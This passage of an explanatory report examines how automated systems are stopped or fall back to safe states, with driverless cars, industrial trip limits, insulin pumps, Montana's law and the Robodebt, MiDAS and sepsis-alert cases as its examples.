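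An operational design domain can have legal force. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and how a company's driverless vehicles may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. When Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, expanded its area and added a new vehicle in 2026, it also had to update its passenger safety plan. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the new plan.

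### How a car hands control to its driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for long periods. The first version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The handover works as follows:

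1. The system detects a trigger. This may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a fault in the system. The driver can also be the trigger, by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.
2. The system issues a *transition demand*, a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops. The system keeps driving.
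3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration.
4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, the system turns off.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the system waits at least ten seconds from the start of the demand and then begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
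6. The system then turns off, and the driver can't use it again until the next time the engine starts.

This gives the distance a car needs when nobody responds. At speed *v*, in metres per second, it travels for ten seconds and then brakes:

$$d=10v+\frac{v^2}{2\times4}$$

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 + 163 = 524 metres and takes about 19 seconds to stop. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres. Before a planned event such as an exit, the system must leave enough distance for the car to stop when it demands that the driver take over. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre. Roadworks that appear 200 metres ahead leave no time for this. The system then has to slow down or brake hard by itself, because it remains responsible for driving until the driver takes over.

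If the driver falls asleep, the car could drive for about a minute and cover more than two kilometres before it stops. The system must treat a driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have shown that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before the transition demand begins. This delay is acceptable if the system is working properly, since it can still drive. Waiting is much more dangerous if the fault is in the system, so the regulation allows the minimum risk manoeuvre to start immediately after a severe failure.

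This procedure has a trigger, a time limit and a safe state, unlike the stop button in the EU's AI Act. But the manufacturer writes the list of situations that lead to a transition demand, and the approval authority can only assess whether the list is adequate. The safe state depends on whether the car can change lanes by itself. If it can, it may reach the hard shoulder, but otherwise it will stop in its own lane, possibly in fast traffic. The procedure also relies on a driver who can take over, although driver experiments and the Air France 447 accident of 2009 give reason to doubt that a few seconds are always enough.

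A driver can normally override the system by steering firmly enough, but the system may weaken or suppress a steering input that would cause an imminent collision. This is sensible when a startled driver swerves towards a lorry. However, it means the regulation lets the system overrule the driver in some emergencies, which a rule giving humans ultimate control would forbid.

### Rules for vehicles without a driver

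A driverless taxi can't hand control to anyone on board, so it must reach the minimal risk condition on its own. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer needs a safety management system and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that monitoring continues after the vehicles enter service.

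This approach is more flexible than Regulation 157, and it needs to be, because nobody can list every situation a city taxi will meet. It also makes the authority's job harder, because an inspector can check with a stopwatch whether a car waits ten seconds but has to judge whether a long safety argument is convincing.

In the United States, states regulate much of how driverless vehicles operate. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents as a comprehensive update. Several of them concern emergencies:

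- When officials send an emergency message about an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area within two minutes, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) explains.
- The company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*.
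- Police can cite the company for its vehicles' traffic violations, Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a distinction between *remote drivers*, who drive a vehicle from elsewhere and need a permit, and *remote assistants*, who help it without driving and need only an ordinary licence.

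The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as one to "issue direction" to the fleet to leave or avoid the area. A company could therefore meet the limit while one of its cars is still stopped in front of a fire engine.

### One vehicle or the whole fleet

Stopping the whole fleet is appropriate when all the vehicles may have the same problem, but not when the problem is local to one vehicle, such as a dirty sensor or a blocked road. Driverless taxis from one company largely share their software, so a mistake by one is evidence that the others could make it too. This differs from human drivers, where one person running a red light gives the police no reason to suspend everyone else's licence.

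Several measures lie between these extremes:

| Measure | Who or what starts it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle stops | The vehicle's software | The rest of the fleet |
| Vehicles leave an area | Emergency officials | Service elsewhere |
| Smaller fleet | Company or regulator | The same service with fewer vehicles |
| Narrower ODD | Company or regulator | Service on other roads or in other conditions |
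| Suspension of driverless service | Company or regulator | At most, testing with a driver on board |

A smaller fleet reduces the total number of accidents but doesn't make any vehicle safer. California tried limiting the fleet of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned. According to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 cars in August 2023, after a vehicle struck a fire engine. Another crash ended the service two months later.

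### The suspension of Cruise

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the crash. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again.

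Pulling over is usually the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, because it takes the car out of traffic. Here, it would have been safer for the car to stay where it first stopped. Pulling over automatically after a collision is therefore dangerous unless the car first establishes that nobody is under or beside it. If it can't tell, it should stay where it is until a person has checked.

On 3 October, Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shared the full video. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in November 2024,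 Cruise admitted giving the federal road-safety agency a false report about the crash. That report went to a different agency, but the admission makes the DMV's account more credible.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It ended the commercial service on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Concealment is a good reason to suspend a fleet even if the crash was a rare accident, because a regulator that depends on the company for video and data can't estimate the risk if the company withholds them.

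The California DMV's suspension of Cruise covered both commercial service and testing without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and allowed Cruise to keep testing with a safety driver. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could resume driverless operation, and requesting a hearing did not pause the order. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. A later California State Assembly paper lists Waymo as the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service.

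### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying still, unlike the Cruise car two years earlier, which had moved when it shouldn't have.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that these answers usually come promptly. That evening, requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them. The SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, also describes the effects on emergency services.

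| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark traffic signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and later have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled car delays by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
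| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless vehicles |

A total of 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.

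The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved stalled Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, probably most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

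The counts could be too low or too high. City staff were busy with the emergency and did not record every obstruction. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops include cars caught in ordinary traffic or behind other stationary vehicles, and that it can't always tell whether a car really needed help. The city considers it hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The delayed ambulance and the calls to the hotline are better evidence of a public hazard than the number of stops.

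It was reasonable for each car to wait for confirmation at a dark junction, but such waits can immobilise much of a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour of driving, so about 13 arrive each minute, fewer than the 20 the assistants can answer.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the remaining *M* send only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

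$$\frac{M}{20}=20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M=400.$$

The other 400 cars are stationary, and each request takes about 20 minutes to answer. If the company doubled its fleet to 1,600 without hiring more assistants, there would still be only 400 cars moving, and 1,200 would block the streets. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of assistants to cars at the hearing, so the true ratio may be quite different. But the calculation supports the city's request that emergency plans scale with fleet size.

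No car can detect this problem from its own camera, so the trigger has to be fleet-wide. A company could monitor how long cars wait for an answer and stop accepting new trips once the average exceeds, say, two minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. In the example, if marking the area cut requests to one per 50 minutes of driving, only 16 would arrive each minute and the fleet could keep moving.

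Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. did not clear the streets, because cars without passengers still had to drive to a depot or a parking space. A fleet therefore needs a safe state of its own. For a taxi fleet in a power cut, this might mean cars stop taking passengers before the assistants fall behind, and park away from main roads and fire stations. Waymo had already begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m., because its own facilities had lost power.

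California's new rules address some of these failures by requiring companies to answer within 30 seconds, so leaving a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes would break them. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit would cover the delayed ambulance, but it seems too long when a house is on fire. It also gives a company no reason to disengage its fleet before the streets fill up, unless the company expects the penalties and plans for them.

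### A ban on freeways alone

In November 2026, California narrowed Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) instead of suspending its whole service. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", but service continued on city streets.

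Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Its cars share software, so a car that can't recognise a construction zone in California probably can't recognise one in Arizona.

A narrower measure would have kept the cars off only the stretches of freeway with roadworks. But that would have required an accurate list of closures or cars that could recognise them, which these cars had failed to do. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen, and later resumed the rides. A wider restriction is easier to justify once a narrower one has failed, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's finding that the incursions recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions.

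Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. If that figure held on freeways, the ban would put passengers who switched to human drivers at greater risk. But an average over all roads is weak evidence about construction zones, where the people most at risk are road workers rather than passengers. Before the cars return, Waymo must address the fault directly by showing that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other hazards.

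### Trip limits in industrial plants

Factories and power stations have used automatic stops for decades. A *trip limit* is the temperature, pressure or other physical value at which a safety system takes over and moves the plant to a safe state. The safety system normally has separate sensors, logic and valves from the controller that runs the plant from minute to minute.

Engineers work backwards from the point of danger. Suppose a chemical reactor becomes dangerous at 200 °C, and the worst plausible fault heats it by 4 °C a minute. Once the safety system acts, cooling takes three minutes to stop the rise. The sensors may read up to 3 °C too low. The trip limit must then be no higher than

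$$200-(4\times3)-3=185\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

If normal operation never exceeds 165 °C, it stays at least 20 degrees below the automatic stop. The engineers might set an alarm at 175 °C, which gives staff two and a half minutes to correct the problem before the stop. If staff need five minutes, the alarm has to be at 165 °C and may go off in normal operation. The plant may then need a slower process or faster cooling.

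To avoid depending on one sensor, many plants use three and act when any two read above the limit. If each has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous temperature, independently of the others, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.03%. A sensor that reads falsely high also can't stop the plant by itself. The benefit is much smaller if a technician has miscalibrated all three in the same way.

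This is a very good way to limit an AI controller because nobody has to determine whether the AI is faulty. The AI can adjust the reactor freely below 185 °C, and the safety system acts on the temperature regardless of the AI's output. The AI must not be able to change the limit or the safety system's sensors. The method works less well where no sensor measures the harm, as with a wrongly refused loan.

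A trip also needs a safe state that lasts. Engineers often fit a fuel valve with a spring that closes it when electricity fails, so a power cut makes the plant safer. A cooling pump, by contrast, needs power to keep the plant safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. But their fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling.

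On an electricity grid, as with Waymo's stops, disconnections that are each correct can together cause a disaster. A protective relay disconnects a line that appears overloaded or faulty, which protects that line but shifts its current onto others. Such disconnections spread the August 2003 blackout across parts of the United States and Canada, where about 50 million people lost power. An AI grid controller therefore needs limits on the state of the whole network as well as on each line.

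### The insulin pump's preset dose

Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm raises or lowers the flow of insulin. If the sensor's signal disappears for too long, the pump typically returns to a preset hourly dose that the patient and their doctor have chosen.

Suppose the preset dose is 0.8 units an hour, and the algorithm is giving 2.4 units an hour after a large dinner when the signal fails. The patient then sleeps for eight hours.

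| What the pump does | Insulin overnight | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | None | Dangerously high glucose by morning |
| Continues at the last dose | 19.2 units | Life-threatening low glucose |
| Returns to the preset dose | 6.4 units | Imperfect control, but usually safe |

The preset dose is a good fallback because it needs neither the sensor nor the algorithm, starts without waking the patient, and is tolerable until someone can fix the problem in the morning. The bank's fixed rules for screening payments have similar advantages. A driverless car has no equivalent, because no preset steering and speed would be safe on an unknown road for even a few seconds.

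If the patient's glucose is already low when the signal fails, the pump should probably pause the insulin for a while instead of delivering the preset dose. The preset dose can't get through a blocked tube, so the patient also needs a pen or syringe.

The fallback can also go out of date while the automation works. If the patient loses weight and needs only 0.5 units an hour, the algorithm compensates and nobody notices that the preset is still 0.8. The first night without a sensor is then riskier than it would have been a year earlier. Someone has to review the fallback regularly, even when the main system works perfectly.

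### What Montana removed from its law

In 2025 Montana considered making such preparation compulsory for power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, would have required companies to be able to return control from AI to people. The version that became law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), dropped that requirement.

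| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", with exceptions |
| Ability to stop | The deployer must be able to disable AI control and revert to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Harm from stopping | The deployer must consider disruption, as appropriate, before a full shutdown | No such duty |
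| Fallback | The deployer must have one, in a policy that it tests and reviews every year | No express duty |
| Risk-management policy | Must allow the facility to keep operating without AI | Must be reasonable and consider recognised standards |

The bill as introduced was fairly well designed. It dealt with the harm a shutdown can cause, and the annual test would have given a power company a reason to check whether its staff could still run the plant by hand. But like the EU's Article 14, it set no criterion for when to stop.

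The duty enacted in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) is much weaker. The deployer does not have to develop its policy until "after deploying the system", and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The company must consider guidance such as NIST's risk-management framework, whose playbook discusses deactivating systems, but it does not have to follow it. The law also leaves "consequential decision" undefined. An AI that adjusts a water plant's pumps thousands of times a day may never make a decision that a court would recognise as consequential, even though those adjustments together determine whether the water is safe.

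MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) treats the amendment as a softening of the bill, whose main purpose was to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions. Under the Act, such restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI control of infrastructure as an example of such an interest, and the enacted version replaced it with the development of a risk-management policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a Montana regulator could still defend a rule requiring a working shut-off, but it would have to persuade a court that the rule serves a compelling interest without a statutory example to rely on.

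## Errors that build up in credit, benefits and medicine

A reactor can have a trip limit because a sensor shows the danger as it develops. Nothing similar stops a benefits agency that wrongly bills a few hundred people a day. Each letter looks routine, most of the debts are small, and the people billed don't know about one another. The harm becomes visible only when somebody examines the decisions together, which may not happen for months or years.

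A criterion for stopping such a system therefore has to rest on evidence that someone collects deliberately. The most dependable kind is an audit, in which staff take a random sample of decisions and redo them from the original documents. An audit doesn't rely on victims to complain. A sample of 20 cases will make it obvious if 90% of decisions are wrong, but if 10% are wrong, there is a 12% chance that the sample will include no errors, so detecting lower error rates requires a larger sample.

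Appeals cost the agency less because a tribunal does the checking, but few people appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases. Showing that a method is unlawful, by contrast, doesn't require counting errors. If the method is unlawful, so is every decision that depends on it, so one well-reasoned ruling can justify stopping the system.

Differences in error rates between groups usually take time to detect. Suppose the bank's credit model wrongly refuses 4% of applicants overall but 5% of one group, and 1,000 members of that group apply each month. The bank would expect 40 wrongful refusals in the group each month and find 50. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 6% of months. After a year, the bank would find 600 wrongful refusals instead of 480. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, but by then the model has wrongly refused 120 more people in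 the group than it would have at the overall rate.

In medicine, the most important outcomes are deaths and complications. These depend on many things besides the model, so hospitals also need to track other measures, such as how often the model raises an alert.

### Three systems and how long they ran

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Sepsis alerts, University of Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
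| What it did | Billed people for supposed overpayments of benefits | Accused people of unemployment fraud | Warned staff that a patient might have sepsis |
| Scale | 381,000 people received refunds | About 40,000 people | Alerts rose 43% across 24 hospitals, including Michigan's |
| First warning | Legal advice in 2014, before launch | News reports from about spring 2015 | Nurses' reports in spring 2020 |
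| Stop | 19 November 2019 | August 2015 | April 2020 |
| Delay | Over four years from launch, five from the advice | 22 months from launch, a few from the reports | Three to four weeks from the first Covid-19 patient |
| Final cause | Advice from the government's own senior lawyer, after a lawsuit | Apparently press coverage | Nurses' complaints of too many alerts |

The Michigan news reports are the earliest clearly dated warning, but the people accused must have known much sooner that something was wrong.

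### Robodebt's missed chances to stop

Robodebt compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights. If this average was higher than the income a person had reported, they had to disprove it or repay the difference in benefits.

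Averaging income over the year gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A shop worker might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns the worker $500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 over 13 fortnights, even though the worker owes nothing.

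The department that ran the scheme had evidence of this before launch. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry. That year, lawyers at the social services department advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond when the department contacted them, and failing to respond led to averaging. The scheme began on 1 July 2015, with staff doing much of the work, and moved online a year later.

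By January 2017 public criticism was intense, and the department paused the online system. This was the right moment to stop the system completely, but the department mostly fixed how it treated its users. The department also added a manual step before averaging but kept the averaging itself, so staff were now helping to apply a wrong formula.

On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaged data for another 32 months. The tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

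The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could not order the scheme to stop, but a finding that averaging was unlawful would have made it much harder to defend. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system met legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled that investigation and that another misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people. An outside audit is therefore much stronger if the auditor can draw the sample of cases directly instead of relying on what the agency chooses to provide.

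In August 2018 outside lawyers gave further advice, which officials left in draft. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sued. Her case led government lawyers to recommend asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior counsel, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September that averaging did not comply with the law. Eight weeks later the government announced that it would no longer use averaged income "without other proof points", in the words of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*.

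The government stopped relying on averaging alone eight days before the Federal Court made its orders in another recipient's case. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) nevertheless credits the court with ending the scheme, which closed completely in June 2020. Litigation still mattered, because it led to the advice that officials had avoided seeking for years.

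The government wrote off debts of $1.751 billion and refunded $746 million, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The government had budgeted for the scheme to save $4.8 billion, but it saved about $406 million, less than the $971 million it cost.

### How many people an earlier stop would have spared

A rule could have required the department to stop averaging once more than 10% of averaged debts proved wrong, either on appeal or when staff recalculated a random sample from payslips. If the rule had covered tests before launch, the 2014 analysis would have triggered it, and none of the 381,000 people would have received a bill based on averaging. This counts any difference from the manual figure as an error, but the rate would probably have exceeded 10% even if most of the differences were trivial.

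A weaker version would apply only to the online system, from its start in July 2016. Suppose the department needed until early 2017 to finish its first audit and stop. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 681,292 reviews under the version of the scheme that began in early 2017 and 247,459 under its successor. About 48% of people who received a first letter under the 2017 version ended up with no debt, and the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts in later years. The number of averaged debts that a stop would have prevented is then between

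$$928{,}751\times0.52\times0.52\approx251{,}000\quad\text{and}\quad928{,}751\times0.52\times0.66\approx319{,}000.$$

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each review began with one letter, and the 48% figure also held for the later version.
- The averaging rates for the three financial years from July 2017 also applied to the first months of 2017.
- Each debt belonged to a different person. If some people had several, the stop would have spared fewer people.
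- The department would not have replaced averaging with something equally bad.

A rougher method produces a similar estimate. About 81% of the online system's reviews came after the start of 2017, and 81% of the 381,000 people who received refunds is about 308,000. So a slow, ordinary audit would probably have spared at least a quarter of a million people, though some of them may have owed less under a lawful calculation.

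A threshold based on appeals depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites 424 tribunal decisions against averaging, equal to about 0.1% of the number of people who later received refunds. A rule to stop averaging once tribunals had overturned 1% of all debts would never have stopped it, although the method was unlawful whenever the department relied on it alone. The department should have divided by the number of appeals decided. A high share of successful appeals would not have proved that most debts were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those with debts, but it would have been a good reason to suspend averaging and audit the remaining debts.

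The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. They would make an agency more likely to stop using an automated system, but they don't set a level of error at which it must do so.

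### Fraud findings without a chance to appeal

An appeals threshold would have worked even less well in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of their wages. Simply failing to return a questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling.

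In an earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the system gave people little or no notice and in many instances did not allow an administrative appeal. People who don't know about an accusation can't contest it, so a low number of appeals did not show that the findings were right.

The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports roughly 50,000 cases involving roughly 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state review found 93% of the computer's fraud findings it examined were wrong. At that rate, a check of 20 findings in the first month would probably have turned up 18 or 19 errors, and the agency could have stopped the system in 2013 after a few days' work.

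Automated fraud findings ended in August 2015. The company that supplied the software has said it was asked to turn them off only after newspapers had made the problem a big issue. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the station had covered false accusations for about a year by April 2016, when the state auditor published findings on the system. The audit came out eight months after the shutdown, so it could not have been the cause.

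Legal liability came even later. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the state's Supreme Court in 2019 limited a class action to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015. The court did not allow the claimants to seek money from the state until July 2022, and a $20 million settlement followed. The threat of damages seven years later gives an agency little reason to stop promptly.

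Stopping new findings also did not help people the agency had already accused. In May 2017 the agency was still reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. When a system's errors build up over time, a stop should also suspend collection on its past decisions until somebody has checked them.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Robodebt applied a simple arithmetic formula and MiDAS applied rules written by people, so neither relied on machine learning for these decisions. Both systems are still relevant to AI because most of the reasons they kept running had little to do with the software. The agencies did not measure errors against real cases, they put the burden of proof on the people affected, and nobody with power over the system had to act on a bad result. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses both systems alongside algorithmic models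 for detecting fraud.

AI can make errors like Robodebt's harder to detect. A lawyer could see that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful just by reading a description of it. A model that learns from past fraud cases may use a similar shortcut, such as treating irregular earnings as suspicious, without anyone having written it down, so the agency would need an audit to discover it. A learned model can also get worse after launch, so it needs repeated tests. A single test before launch could have been enough for Robodebt, because its formula was equally wrong throughout.

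### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many of them. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts went out automatically, but staff decided on treatment.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first Covid-19 case.

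| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The total number of alerts hardly changed at first because hospitals were cancelling planned operations and had fewer patients, but the share of patients with alerts had already risen by more than half in the third week. A hospital that watched this share could have investigated perhaps a week before the total became alarming. The total matters more for nurses, though, because they have to answer every alert.

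The figures don't show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not test its accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker. The hospital's decision was still reasonable, because staff can answer only so many alerts and many hospitals' sepsis procedures were designed for bacterial infections, not for a new virus. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, made the point about limited capacity in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

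The model had already been doing poorly before the pandemic. In a study of Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the patients with sepsis. It stayed in use despite its weak accuracy, perhaps because missed cases go unnoticed, whereas nurses notice a flood of alerts within days.

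### Pausing a clinical model or a credit model today

A hospital can pause a model by putting it in *silent mode*, in which the software keeps calculating scores but only analysts see them. It can also raise the alert threshold or turn alerts off on certain wards. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that calls for continued monitoring after deployment and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance lets each hospital set the level at which to pause a model.

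Medical-device regulators mostly require manufacturers to report harm and correct faults. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days. No general rule requires a device to come off the market when its accuracy drops by a set amount, such as five points. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a closer assessment.

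The EU's Medical Device Regulation is better suited to harm that builds up. Under Article 88, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer must decide in advance how it will detect such an increase and over what period. A report doesn't by itself take a device out of use, but a manufacturer that has reason to believe its device no longer meets the regulation must correct, withdraw or recall it. Software that a hospital built for its own use may fall outside some of these duties.

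A lender that withdraws a credit model can return to its previous model, use a simpler scorecard based on a credit bureau's score, send applications to human underwriters, or stop lending to the affected customers. Returning to the previous model is usually fastest. But if the fault came from a data supplier changing a format, the previous model may receive the same bad data, so at least one fallback should use a different source. US lenders can't pause for long, because they generally have to notify an applicant of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

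Differences in outcomes between groups are a growing reason to withdraw or change a credit model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. After a finding of unfair effects, a lender should also invite applicants the old model rejected to reapply, because stopping the model helps only future applicants.

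### Automated approvals and human refusals

The main objection to stopping these systems is that people need the decisions they make. An unemployed person can't wait three months for an agency to process a claim by hand, and a patient with sepsis may have only hours to get treatment.

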